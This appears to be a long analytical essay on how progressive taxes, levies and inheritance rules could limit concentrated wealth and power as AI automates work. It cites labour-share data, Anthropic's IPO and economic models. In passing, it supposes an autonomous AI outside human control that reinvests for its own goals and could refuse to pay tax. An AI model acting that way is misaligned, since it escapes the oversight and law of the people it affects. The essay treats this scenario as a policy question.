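American workers' share of income in the business sector outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the share at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010.

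By a broader measure, which covers the whole economy, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which they are below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

Most of the fall came before modern AI, so it is weak evidence that full automation has begun. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent productivity gains predate modern AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). The Bureau's figures are consistent with this. Over the past year, total hours worked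 rose by 0.2%, output per hour by 2.4% and real hourly pay by only 0.7%. So far workers have kept their jobs, but their share is falling because their pay is growing more slowly than their output.

These numbers fit the scenario in which AI is a tool, perhaps with partial automation in some fields, such as coding. They don't rule out the other two, because AI's income share rises at first in all three. Stronger evidence of full automation would be a fast-falling labour share with shrinking hours and no rise in pay for the remaining work. The long decline is also a problem for anyone who relies on the labour correction today. If capital and labour are complements, other forces, such as weaker bargaining power, must have outweighed the benefit workers get from more capital.

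The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, considers fears of a collapse overblown. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* estimates how far the labour share would have to fall before the government collected less tax than it does now. Starting from 57%, it would have to drop to about 52% within a year. Because the economy keeps growing, it would then have to go on falling, to about 21% by the tenth year, to keep revenue below its starting level. The average decline over the past 73 years was 0.1% a year. (ITIF's measure differs from the Bureau's, so the current 52.7% doesn't mean that the US has crossed the threshold.)

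The estimate suggests that the government could still pay its present bills, even without the extra tax that owners would pay on their larger incomes. But ITIF expects displaced workers to find new jobs because they always have, and full automation would change that. Constant revenue is also the wrong standard for a balance of power. In ITIF's example the economy grows by about half in ten years, so a government with the same revenue would be a third smaller relative to the economy, and smaller still relative to the fastest-growing companies.

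### Diseconomies of scale

Scarce labour mainly restrains owners as a class, while the other two natural limits act on a single company or country that pulls ahead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, discusses both in his essay *Balance of Power* (2025). He starts from economies of scale. If an actor with twice its rival's resources makes more than twice as much progress, even a small lead should grow until one actor has everything.

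One reason this hasn't happened is that large organisations are inefficient. Their departments have conflicting interests, information gets lost on the way up, and distant offices are hard to supervise. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand form almost half a million. These *diseconomies of scale* slow an organisation more as it grows, like the rising resistance, k·s, in the previous section, but they need no legislature to design them or authority to enforce them.

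Buterin argues that automation reduces the inefficiencies of size, because a few people can now run operations that used to need a large staff. AI workers could reduce them much further. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, need no recruitment or training, and don't compete for promotion. In the earlier example, an actor with a 5% growth advantage stopped at a 10% share, because each point of share added half a point of resistance. If that resistance comes from the inefficiencies of size and automation cuts it to a tenth of a point, the same actor stops at 50%.

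Some of these costs will remain. A company with a million AI agents will still have to divide up the work, catch errors and make sure the agents pursue its goals rather than their own. Nobody knows how quickly these costs rise as a company grows, so it would be unwise to assume either that they will vanish or that they will stop a leading company in time.

### Diffusion

*Diffusion*, the spread of technology, skills and control from the leader to others, reduces the leader's growth advantage. Employees take what they know to competitors, rivals take products apart and copy them, and poorer countries import equipment that richer ones developed. Inventors therefore tend to keep only a small part of what their inventions are worth. Trammell and Patel give the example of railways, where most of the gains went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried.

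Full automation closes some of these channels. An AI worker doesn't resign and join a rival. Poor countries have been able to catch up because imported machines made their underused workers much more productive, and that advantage disappears when production no longer needs workers. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital it starts with.

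Buterin adds that companies can now spread the use of a product without spreading control over it. The buyer of a steam engine could take it apart, learn how it worked and build another. The customer of an AI company typically sends requests over the internet and gets back answers. The model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay on the company's computers, and the company can change the model or cut the customer off. Barr hopes that competition will make AI a cheap commodity, as it did with the internet. That would share the benefits widely, but the companies would still control the models.

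Open-weight models are the main exception. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them, and nobody can take them back. As of December 2026, the best ones are Chinese and some months behind the best models sold to the public. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the full gap is larger.

A steady lag is reassuring in one way, because a follower that is always six months behind grows as fast as the leader. But the same lag leaves a larger gap when progress is faster. If the leader's computing power doubles every six months, a follower six months behind has half as much. If it doubles every month, the follower has one sixty-fourth as much, which might be too little to resist the leader. Published weights also spread only the software, which everyone can copy, and people who download a model still have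 to buy or rent the chips to run it.

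## Progressive taxes when income comes from capital and AI

If scarce labour, the difficulty of managing a large organisation and imitation by rivals stop holding back the largest actors, the law has to restrain them more. A progressive tax is the obvious candidate because it slows the growth of the largest fortunes most, though how much depends on what is taxed.

A tax on holdings lowers a fortune's annual growth rate by roughly the same number of percentage points however fast the fortune is growing. A tax on gains takes a fraction of the growth, so it automatically takes more points from a faster-growing fortune. Suppose only the very rich pay a tax on gains, at a rate of 40%. It takes 4 points a year from a fortune growing at 10%, and 22 points from one growing at 55%. If everyone else's wealth grows at 5%, the faster fortune still pulls ahead, because the tax only reduces its growth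 advantage from 50 points to 28. Removing that advantage would take a rate of about 91%.

These figures assume that the tax counts the whole gain, which most income taxes don't. In the United States, a worker owes tax on each month's pay, but a shareholder owes nothing on a rise in the share price until they sell and *realise* the gain. Someone who never sells can become extremely rich with hardly any taxable income.

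### Shares that rise unsold

Anthropic, the AI company behind the chatbot Claude, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest public offering ever (*Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, Scripps News, 2026). *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders sold about 3.38 million shares, or 1.4% of their holding, for $280 million. Each kept between 237 and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the next day's price of $85.

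If all of that $280 million counts as a gain and the tax rate is 25%, each founder owes $70 million. This is 0.35% of the stake they kept, so the tax's resistance is about a third of a point. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued each stake at $14 billion before the listing. Each founder therefore gained about $6 billion on paper, none of which a tax on wages would have covered. A 25% tax on the whole gain would come to $1.5 billion, more than 20 times the $70 million.

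Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledge isn't an automatic limit, because the company describes it in its filing as voluntary and revocable (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

Taxing gains as they arise would close the gap, but it requires valuing the shares. Anthropic's shares first traded publicly at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 five days later, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). A 5% levy on 240 million shares would be $1.34 billion at the first price and $0.98 billion at the second, a difference larger than the amount each founder received from the sale. A tax office could average the price over several months, or it could take 5% of the shares themselves, which is the same fraction of the fortune at any price. Collecting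 shares would also work for companies with no public price.

Collecting a tax in shares might also reduce owners' control of a company, which a cash tax may leave intact. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's founders own a minority of the company but have 50.1% of the shareholder votes. If they each had to hand over 5% of their voting shares, they would lose their majority. If they could pay the same amount in cash from other sources, they would keep it, though the revenue statistics would look the same.

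### How fast a fortune outgrows a levy

A one-time levy lowers a fortune without changing its growth rate, so the fortune eventually returns to its earlier size. After losing 5%, a fortune must grow by 5.3% to recover, which takes about a year at 5% annual growth and 46 days at 50%. For a levy L and an annual growth rate r, recovery takes ln(1/(1 − L))/ln(1 + r) years.

| One-time levy | Recovery at 5% growth | Recovery at 20% growth | Recovery at 50% growth |
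|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 years | 103 days | 46 days |
| 20% | 4.6 years | 1.2 years | 201 days |
| 50% | 14.2 years | 3.8 years | 1.7 years |

An owner who loses half of a fortune growing at 50% a year recovers in less than two years. The owner is still poorer relative to other people, whose wealth has grown in the meantime, but the loss only delays the owner's rise.

Repeating the levy every year lowers the fortune's growth rate. If the fortune grows by 5% a year before the levy, a 5% levy slightly more than cancels that growth. If it grows by 50%, it still grows by 42.5% after the levy. To bring that down to 5%, the rate at which everyone else's wealth grows, the state would have to take 30% of the fortune every year.

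Tax offices also work slowly. Suppose a 5% levy applies to a fortune's value on 1 January, and the owner pays 15 months later. If the fortune grows by 5% a year, the payment is 4.7% of what the owner has by then. At 50% growth, it is 3%. Legislators could easily fix this by charging the levy on the value at the time of payment.

### Taxing consumption while people do the consuming

Economists usually judge taxes by how much revenue they raise and how much they discourage useful activity, which leads to different advice than judging them as limits on power. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect transformative AI to erode the two main tax bases, first wages and then human consumption.

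In their first stage, AI displaces workers but people still do most of the consuming. Korinek and Lockwood derive a formula for the most that a tax on labour can raise as a share of output:

maximum revenue = (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5, a tax on labour can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 18% when it is 20%, and under 5% when it is 5%. Taxes in the United States currently raise about 25% of output. On these assumptions, a tax on labour could not raise that much by itself if the labour share fell below 29%, even at the revenue-maximising rate of about 88%.

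They would therefore rely mainly on taxing consumption. A constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth, because either way, $100 of wages or existing wealth buys $80 worth of goods. The tax doesn't discourage saving, since people pay the same rate whether they spend this year or in ten years. They roughly estimate that a 37.5% consumption tax could replace all current US taxes. Evasion would limit how high the rate could go, as would people doing more for themselves at home to avoid taxed purchases.

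But a consumption tax is a very weak limit on power. A founder with $20 billion who spends $20 million a year would pay $7.5 million at the 37.5% rate, or 0.04% of the fortune. The tax reduces what the founder could buy if they spent the fortune, but their shares grow as fast as before. Korinek and Lockwood try to maximise human welfare in a model where ownership brings no political power, so we can't infer from their result whether a consumption tax would preserve a balance of power.

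### Why not tax capital straight away?

Korinek and Lockwood warn against taxing productive capital during the first stage. Their argument depends on distinguishing the *normal return*, the least that investors will accept to make an investment, from *rents*, anything they earn beyond that.

Taxing the normal return makes saving less worthwhile, and the effect compounds. If capital earns 5% and the state takes 40% of that, a saver ends up with 17% less after ten years and 44% less after thirty. People respond by investing less, so the economy has fewer machines and produces less. In the model, the government can always replace such a tax with a higher consumption tax and an adjusted wage tax without leaving anyone worse off. Albrecht pointed out that workers bear part of the cost of a capital tax as long as their wages depend on the equipment they use.

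Taxing rents does not have this drawback. Landowners cannot reduce the supply of land in response to a tax, and a monopolist who earns 30% on an investment that would have been worthwhile at 8% will still invest if the difference is taxed. Korinek and Lockwood expect rents to become more valuable as a tax base, and list radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can replicate as examples. A concentrated AI industry might also earn large monopoly rents. But rents are hard to distinguish from rewards for risk. Anthropic's founders could argue that most start-ups fail and that nobody would found one if the state took the gains from those that succeed.

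Their model does leave some room for taxing the normal return in this first stage if evasion or administrative problems prevent the government from raising consumption taxes far enough. Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, would go further. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he observes that most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits despite the theory, and suggests that they do so because it makes the economic system more legitimate. He thinks this benefit may far outweigh the lost investment. Legitimacy is hard to measure, but he has identified something that the standard model omits. The model similarly omits concentrated power.

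A reasonable compromise is to tax capital narrowly at first. A levy on the few largest fortunes would slow the actors who might become dominant, without reducing the return most investors earn. It would still discourage some investment, because the largest investors supply a lot of capital, but much less than a general tax on every machine and data centre would.

### Harvesting autonomous AI

In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing part of it for purposes other than human consumption. They might build more data centres or pursue goals of their own. A consumption tax cannot reach those resources, so Korinek and Lockwood turn to a tax on capital.

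They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. Taking more now leaves less to grow. In the model, an AI entity owns all the capital and decides how much output to spend on its own goals. The government takes a fixed fraction of what remains, people consume the proceeds, and the AI reinvests the rest. The best fraction turns out to be

τ = 1 − β

where β is the weight people put on wellbeing next year compared with this year. If they discount the future by 4% a year, β is 0.96 and the tax is 4%.

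The AI's growth rate doesn't appear in the formula. Faster growth makes waiting more profitable, but it also makes future people richer, so they need the extra income less. With the simple utility function in the main model, these effects cancel exactly. If people are less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later, the second effect is stronger and the tax should rise with growth. Korinek and Lockwood calculate a rate of about 11% for capital that grows by 20% a year before tax, and their formula gives 20% for capital that grows by 50%.

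| Starting with AI capital worth 100, growing by 20% before tax | 4% harvest | 11% harvest |
|---|---|---|
| People's income in the first year | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| AI capital after the first year | 115 | 107 |
| AI capital after 20 years | about 1,690 | about 410 |

In this model, people under the lower tax start with less than half as much income as those under the higher tax, but overtake them after about 14 years if the payments from AI continue.

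The harvest was not designed to restrain the AI, and the AI's capital keeps growing under either rate. People own none of that capital because they consume everything they collect. To regain some ownership, a society would have to harvest more and save part of the proceeds.

Weinzierl also asks why an AI outside human control would allow people to tax it. Korinek and Lockwood's model doesn't answer this, because it assumes the government can tax. They suggest that corporate income tax could provide the legal basis, since it already applies to entities that aren't human. But a company pays because courts, banks and police can make its managers comply, and an AI that had no managers and controlled its own data centres couldn't be made to comply in the same way. The harvesting result is more useful for AI systems that people still control, such as a non-profit's, where people must decide how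 much to distribute and how much to reinvest.

### Which tax bases survive

Growiec and colleagues compare a wider set of taxes, assuming in each case that the state shares the proceeds equally. In their model, physical hardware eventually earns almost all income, and a tax keeps reducing inequality if its base is the scarce input. The table shows their long-run results for full automation, except for the last column, which draws on their discussion and the arguments above.

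| Policy | Income inequality | Inequality of ownership | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital, compute or robots | Falls | Unchanged | Owners can hide or move capital |
| Permits to build compute or robots | Falls | Unchanged | Inspectors must find unlicensed hardware |
| Tax on land or energy | Falls, less reliably | Unchanged | The base is small at first |
| Tax on consumption | Falls, less reliably | Unchanged | Misses whatever owners reinvest |
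| Tax on AI use (*token tax*) | Unchanged | Unchanged | The base shrinks relative to the economy |
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls | Someone must choose the assets |

A token tax applies to the output of AI models, which companies usually measure in *tokens*, or fragments of words. In the short run it might reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because ownership of AI software is more concentrated than ownership of capital. Its effect fades as software becomes abundant and income shifts to hardware owners. In the earlier example, where software's share of income fell from 60% to 13% and then to 1.5%, a 20% token tax would collect 12%, then 2.6%, then 0.3% of national income. A company that owns both the model and the chips could speed up this decline by charging less for tokens and more for renting the hardware.

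Taxes on compute and robots avoid this problem because they fall on the hardware. Korinek and Lockwood classify them as capital taxes and recommend them mainly for the second stage, for the reasons given above. For the first stage, they prefer token taxes on people's private use, with businesses exempt. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a token tax can be a sensible consumption tax for a while but become useless once nearly all income comes from hardware.

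Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal for governments to cap the total production of compute and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. The permit charge would be harder to evade than a tax because companies would have to pay before they build. But a cap on the total would not stop one company from outbidding everyone else, so a balance of power would also need a cap on each holder.

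Land is attractive to tax because nobody can move it abroad or produce less of it in response. But Trammell and Patel put the share of income that goes to natural resources at about 5%, and a tax on those resources cannot raise more than that without making them worthless to own. The share might approach 100% once robot factories and solar panels cover the planet, but that could be long after a dominant actor has emerged.

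### Owning capital or receiving a cheque

*Universal basic capital* gives every person a share of productive capital that they cannot sell or accumulate. A *universal basic income* is a regular cash payment to everyone, which the state could fund with a capital tax. If both distribute the same fraction of all capital income, people receive the same amount at first. But under a universal basic income, the capital still belongs to its original owners.

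The cash payment also needs continual adjustment. If average income grew by 30% a year, a fixed payment would lose 93% of its value relative to that average within ten years. The legislature can link the payment to capital income, but Growiec and colleagues expect the owners to lobby for a slower rise. A share of capital is more automatic than a cash payment because it grows with the capital stock. Korinek and Lockwood add that such a share works as insurance, since it pays little if AI disappoints and a lot if AI transforms the economy.

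There is also a political case for people owning shares rather than relying on benefits. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that people who can no longer earn a wage and depend on a cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power. Shareholders have property rights. A government can violate those too, but in most countries cutting a benefit is easier than confiscating shares.

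Imas thinks the main risk is choosing the wrong assets. If the government gives everyone shares in today's leading AI company and an unknown robotics company comes to dominate the economy, the shares may be worthless. He also warns that such a scheme would take too long to help people who lose their jobs in the next six months, so they would need cash in the meantime. Trammell suggests in the same conversation that the state could use a broad tax to buy shares and hand them out, which would spread the cost over everyone rather than expropriating whichever company is best known at the time.

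A one-time distribution of capital would not preserve citizens' share if they spent more of their returns than other owners did. Suppose citizens own 20% of all capital, it earns 50% a year, and they live on half of their return while the other owners reinvest everything. The citizens' capital then grows by 25% a year and everyone else's by 50%, so the citizens' share falls to about 4% after ten years. If they reinvested everything too, they would keep their 20% but have no capital income left to live on. To keep them at 20% while they spend part of their return, the state would have to transfer new shares to them each year. It could get those shares through an annual levy on the largest holders, payable in shares.

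It also matters who votes the shares. If a public fund votes them for everyone, the government that controls the fund may itself become the dominant actor. If nobody votes them, the founders keep control and the scheme distributes only the company's income.

### Why the tax has to be progressive

Korinek and Lockwood analyze a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone in an economy that runs on capital alone. They find that, as the tax rate rises without limit, everyone's consumption becomes equal and nobody has a reason to save less. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax is efficient, but object that capital still becomes completely concentrated.

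A flat tax takes the same proportion from everyone, so the rich still earn higher returns and the largest fortunes keep outgrowing the rest. Eventually, one person could own every factory even if everyone consumed the same amount. Trammell and Patel conclude that to prevent this, expected lifetime taxes must take a larger fraction of a large fortune than of a small one.

A progressive consumption tax might do this in theory, since people or their heirs eventually spend what they save. But rich owners can put off spending until a government lowers the rate. Trammell and Patel therefore favour a progressive tax on capital, especially on large inheritances. They concede that if people cared only about income, the state could own all the capital and share out the proceeds, but that would replace many owners with one.

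Progressive taxes would slow growth more than they do today. When growth depends on new technology, a lower saving rate makes the economy smaller than it would have been but doesn't slow its growth permanently, whereas it does if growth comes from capital producing more capital. If capital earns 50% a year and owners reinvest 80% of that, the economy grows by 40% a year. If a tax cuts reinvestment to 60%, the economy grows by 30% a year, and after ten years it is less than half the size it would have been. It is still about 14 times its starting size, so a society that valued a balance of power could decide to accept the slower growth, though that choice would be harder for a country with a fast-growing rival.

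Trammell and Patel also discuss requiring the rich to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as US law already requires of charitable foundations. The current 5% minimum would do little to slow growth at the returns they expect. A foundation earning 50% would still grow by more than 40% a year. The state would also have to define spending carefully, because an owner could otherwise meet the requirement by funding research that made the fortune grow faster.

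### The objection to taxing AI use

Some of the companies that would pay a tax on AI have themselves raised the idea. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has discussed a token tax, and that OpenAI has suggested policymakers may need to consider higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, as well as levies on returns from AI.

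ITIF opposes any tax on tokens, compute or automation. It argues that firms would pay more tax as they used more AI to reduce waste or serve customers, and that small businesses would suffer most because large technology companies can absorb the cost. In its view, taxing compute now makes as little sense as taxing tractors would have when farms were mechanising. It says governments that need money should improve consumption taxes and remove poorly designed tax breaks instead.

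ITIF's argument is largely right as long as AI remains a tool, and it agrees with Korinek and Lockwood's advice not to tax business inputs. A token tax could even strengthen a dominant AI company if it applied only to sales, because the company's customers would pay it while the company's own use of the model for research or operations went untaxed. But ITIF is concerned with productivity and revenue, and assumes that labour income won't collapse. Its argument doesn't extend to a tax on the largest owners, and its tractor comparison fails under full automation, because a tractor still needed a farmer, who could also sell their labour elsewhere.

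### Verdicts for the three scenarios

While AI remains a tool, progressive taxes can still limit power, but only if they cover more than realised income. Most people earn wages, and the largest fortunes often grow only a few percentage points faster than others. An annual levy of 5% on the very largest fortunes would offset an advantage of about five points. Existing taxes on realised income offset far less for a founder who sells 1.4% of their shares. Governments should tax large gains whether or not the owner sells, and leave ordinary investment and business use of AI alone.

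Partial automation is the hardest case to judge. The wealth of a leading AI company's owners might grow 50 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's while most families still live on wages, and a broad capital tax would reduce those wages. A 40% tax on the owners' full gains, with everyone else exempt, would lower that advantage to 28 points. The owners would then take about 16 years, rather than nine, to go from 1% of all wealth to half, so the tax would delay that outcome but not prevent it. Consumption taxes and taxes on rents can fund the state in the meantime, and the best time to start distributing shares is before the owners have enough influence to block it.

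Under full automation, taxes on wages collect almost nothing and the token tax becomes less important. A consumption tax can still support people's living standards, but it doesn't restrain the owners of capital. Only a steeply progressive tax on capital or compute can limit an actor's share of the total, and the proceeds have to become other people's capital. If one actor grows 50 percentage points a year faster than the rest, holding it to a fifth of the total takes a 40% annual levy, ten times Korinek and Lockwood's basic harvest rate. If the actor is an AI system that can refuse to pay, the tax fails whatever its rate.

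## Inheritance rules when fortunes grow faster and owners need not die

The levies in the previous section would take part of a living owner's fortune every year. Inheritance rules apply about once a generation, when an owner dies, and divide or tax the fortune before it reaches people who did not build it. Whether that is often enough depends on how fast the fortune grows and whether the owner dies at all.

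### What each rule breaks up

The US estate tax takes 40% of anything above $15 million per person, though a surviving spouse inherits tax-free, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trusts* (2026). The IRS's *Estate Tax Returns Filed for Wealthy Decedents, Filing Years 2015–2024* (2026) lists only 7,195 returns in 2024, with a total tax of $23.3 billion. Britain's inheritance tax has the same 40% rate, but the threshold is normally only £325,000, according to the government's guide *Trusts and Inheritance Tax*. Since April 2026, the first £2.5 million of family business assets per person has been exempt and the rest taxed at an effective 20%, according to MP Estate Planning's *Inheritance Tax on Trusts at the 10-Year Charge*.

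*Compulsory division* prevents an owner from leaving everything to one child. In France, for example, a parent with two children must leave each of them at least a third of the estate. Parts of Germany once had a similar rule for farmland, while in other parts a single heir took the whole farm. Bartels, Jäger and Obergruber (2020), in *Long-Term Effects of Equal Sharing*, compared places on either side of the old boundaries and found that equal division spread land more evenly. The areas that divided land equally also have higher average incomes today, which the researchers link to small farmers taking up industrial work on the side.

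The *rule against perpetuities* limits how long the dead can control property through a trust, in which a trustee manages assets for beneficiaries. The traditional rule requires a trust to end within 21 years of the death of the last beneficiary who was alive when the trust began. The rule is part of a long struggle over family land in English law. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan, 2023) discusses the *fee tail*, which kept land within one line of descent, and the *common recovery*, a lawsuit that owners used to turn such land back into ordinary property.

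Charitable foundations have no heirs, so none of these rules breaks them up. The 5% minimum payout in US law limits their growth instead.

### A tax at death as yearly resistance

If a tax takes a fraction T of a fortune once every N years, its average resistance is

resistance = −ln(1 − T)/N

A 40% tax every 30 years lowers a fortune's growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year (−ln(0.6)/30). That is about a third of the growth of a fortune earning 5% a year, but a fortune earning 30% still grows by more than 28%. Britain's 20% rate on large family businesses, charged at the same interval, lowers growth by only about 0.7 points.

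Turning the formula round gives the rate that would cancel a growth advantage of g, which is T = 1 − e^(−gN).

| Growth advantage | Tax every year | Every 10 years | Every 30 years | Every 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3% | 26% | 59% | 83% |
| 10 points | 10% | 63% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 50 points | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Even a high enough inheritance tax may come too late. A family with 1% of a country's wealth and a ten-point advantage in annual growth would hold 17% after 30 years, before a 95% tax reduced its share to 1% again. With a 50-point advantage, the family would own half the country's wealth after about nine years, when the founder might be 50 and in good health.

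The same formula applies to compulsory division. When two heirs split a fortune equally, each one's share is equivalent to the whole fortune losing 2.3 percentage points of growth a year over 30 years, a larger reduction than under a 40% tax. But the family as a whole loses nothing. Heirs who pool their shares in a holding company still act as one owner, and an only child inherits everything.

### What the American tax really takes

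Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns for 2010 to 2020. Estate and gift taxes took only 0.03% to 0.04% of the group's wealth each year, so in practice they did little to slow the growth of these fortunes.

About 1% of the group died each year. If every estate had paid 40%, the tax would have taken around 0.4% of the group's wealth a year. Married people's estates paid only 0.8% of their wealth, because spouses inherit tax-free. Single people's estates paid about 7%. Their executors reported assets at 39% of the Forbes estimate. Deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, removed more than half of that, and the tax took 39% of the rest. Balkir and colleagues think the gap between the reported values and the Forbes estimates probably reflects techniques for undervaluing assets, though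 Forbes may overestimate some fortunes.

The share of US household wealth held by roughly the richest 400 rose from 0.9% in 1982 to 4.1% in 2025. That is equivalent to their wealth growing about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than total household wealth, after tax, although newcomers replaced many of the original members. An additional tax every 30 years would have to take about 66% of their wealth to cancel this advantage.

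Faster growth also lets owners keep a larger share of their fortunes out of reach of the estate tax. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, an owner sells assets worth $100 million to a family trust in exchange for a promissory note at 2% interest. If the assets grow by 10% a year, the trust repays $102 million after one year and keeps $8 million free of gift tax. With a three-year note, it keeps $27 million. At 50% annual growth, the same three-year note would move $231 million out of the owner's estate.

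### Owners that never die

A tax at death would limit fortunes less if medicine let people live longer, as it could. If people inherited every 60 years instead of every 30, a 40% tax would offset only 0.85 percentage points of a fortune's annual growth, and an owner who never died would never pay it. Trammell told Patel that rich people who have few children may not fall behind in the long run if they can live forever.

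Trusts already keep many American fortunes free of the time limit once imposed by the rule against perpetuities. From the mid-1990s, many states dropped the rule to attract business, with encouragement from banking lobbyists, according to the law professor Ray Madoff in the ABA Journal's *States’ Repeal of Rule Against Perpetuities Creates US Aristocracy, Law Prof Says*. Some states now let a trust last 350 or 1,000 years, and others set no limit.

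These trusts avoid a separate federal tax that is meant to cover transfers that skip a generation. Galle, Gamage and Lord (2025) explain in *Taxing Dynasties* that the exemption depends on what the assets are worth when they enter the trust. A founder could put in shares worth $13.5 million just before a company's stock market listing, and if they rose to $135 billion, the whole amount would stay exempt. Galle and colleagues estimate that perpetually exempt trusts hold at least $4.5 trillion, and that 80% to 90% of the wealth rich families have set aside for heirs will never face the estate tax.

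A company can outlast its shareholders. When a shareholder dies, the estate tax applies to the shares, and the company keeps all its assets. If a foundation owns the shares, no death triggers the tax.

Heirs have also limited old fortunes, because sooner or later one of them spends the money. Trammell and Patel expect owners to invest in "commitment technology" that prevents this. A human trustee can already refuse to hand over the capital, but trustees retire, and beneficiaries can sometimes win them over. An AI agent might follow a founder's instructions for centuries, reinvesting nearly all the returns and voting the shares the same way even if the heirs objected. That would recreate the fee tail, and the heirs would need a modern version of the common recovery to escape it.

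### When wages no longer rebuild a fortune

Today, someone who inherits nothing can still become fairly rich. A worker who saves $20,000 a year at a 5% return has $1.3 million after 30 years. Without wages, the same person would have nothing to invest, so even a high return wouldn't help them.

Trammell and Patel therefore expect that under full automation, a child's eventual wealth would depend mainly on how much the parents own per child and what fraction of it they pass on. The knowledge and culture parents pass on would no longer make much difference. A family that spent its capital and that family's descendants could essentially never recover. Inheritance law would then largely determine how wealth is distributed, even though a tax at death would be far too slow to restrain the largest owners.

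Longer lives would make this worse. If parents kept their capital until they died at 120, their children might wait until 90 to own anything substantial, with no wages in the meantime.

### Taxing by date instead of death

The obvious fix is to tax fortunes on fixed dates instead of at death. Britain already does this for most trusts, which pay up to 6% of their value every ten years, according to the tax authority, HMRC. This slows a trust's growth by up to 0.6 percentage points a year. Germany taxes family foundations every 30 years as if an owner had just died and left two children, a rule that the legal publisher IWW traces to a 1974 reform. Stiftung&Sponsoring's *Damit das Erbe in der Familienstiftung bleibt* (2018) puts the tax on a foundation worth €1 billion at €282 million, or 1.1 percentage points a year. Both taxes slow growth many times more than the tax the richest Americans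 pay at death.

A cap can make such a tax negligible for the largest trusts. Britain has capped the charge at £5 million per decade for trusts that, in October 2024, held certain exempt assets, mostly foreign ones, according to HMRC's *Capping Inheritance Tax trust charges for excluded property in trusts*. The cap takes effect at about £83 million. For a trust worth £1 billion, the capped charge averages only 0.05% of its value a year, and for one worth £10 billion, 0.005%.

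Galle and colleagues propose that American trusts pay a small percentage of their value each year, such as 1%, as an advance on later estate tax. For trusts that are permanently exempt from estate tax, the payment would be a minimum tax, since there would be no later bill to credit it against. The reasoning is partly political. A family that expects an enormous bill at death has a strong reason to fight for repeal, and still has all the money to do it with. Yearly payments would reduce how much the family could gain from repeal.

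However, a 1% payment offsets only a one-point advantage. The table above shows that cancelling a 50-point advantage would take 39% a year, which would turn the inheritance rule into the steep capital tax described in the previous section. Changing the trigger solves the timing problem, but legislators would still have to choose a rate that matches the growth.

### Taxing what a person receives

Another approach is to add up everything a person receives in gifts and bequests over a lifetime, and tax the total. Suppose everyone can receive $10 million tax-free and pays 40% on the rest. If an owner leaves $1 billion to one heir, the heir owes $396 million. If the owner divides it equally among 100 people, the state collects nothing, but the fortune now has 100 owners, which is a good result if the purpose is to limit power.

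A strict cap on lifetime receipts would go further. An heir could receive no more than the maximum, whether the fortune had reached $1 billion or $1 trillion, so faster growth wouldn't weaken the cap. It would still apply only when the owner transferred wealth. The law would also have to treat money in a family trust as received, or owners would leave everything there.

Trammell and Patel suggest combining a tax on large inheritances with a subsidy for small ones, perhaps starting with a "baby bonus" for every child. The estate tax reported in 2024 would provide only roughly $6,500 for each of the about 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year. If invested in a broad range of companies, the money would at least grow with the economy. But a young person who spent it all at 18 could not earn it back under full automation, so Trammell and Patel consider maximum spending rates for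 people who own little.

### Spending rules that follow returns

The 5% payout rule restrains the growth of a foundation that earns 6% or 7%, but it would barely slow one that earns 50%, as the previous section showed. Trammell and Patel add that foundations can already avoid much of the rule.

A better rule would tie the payout to the return. To stop a foundation from growing faster than average wealth, the required payout is

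payout = 1 − (1 + n)/(1 + R)

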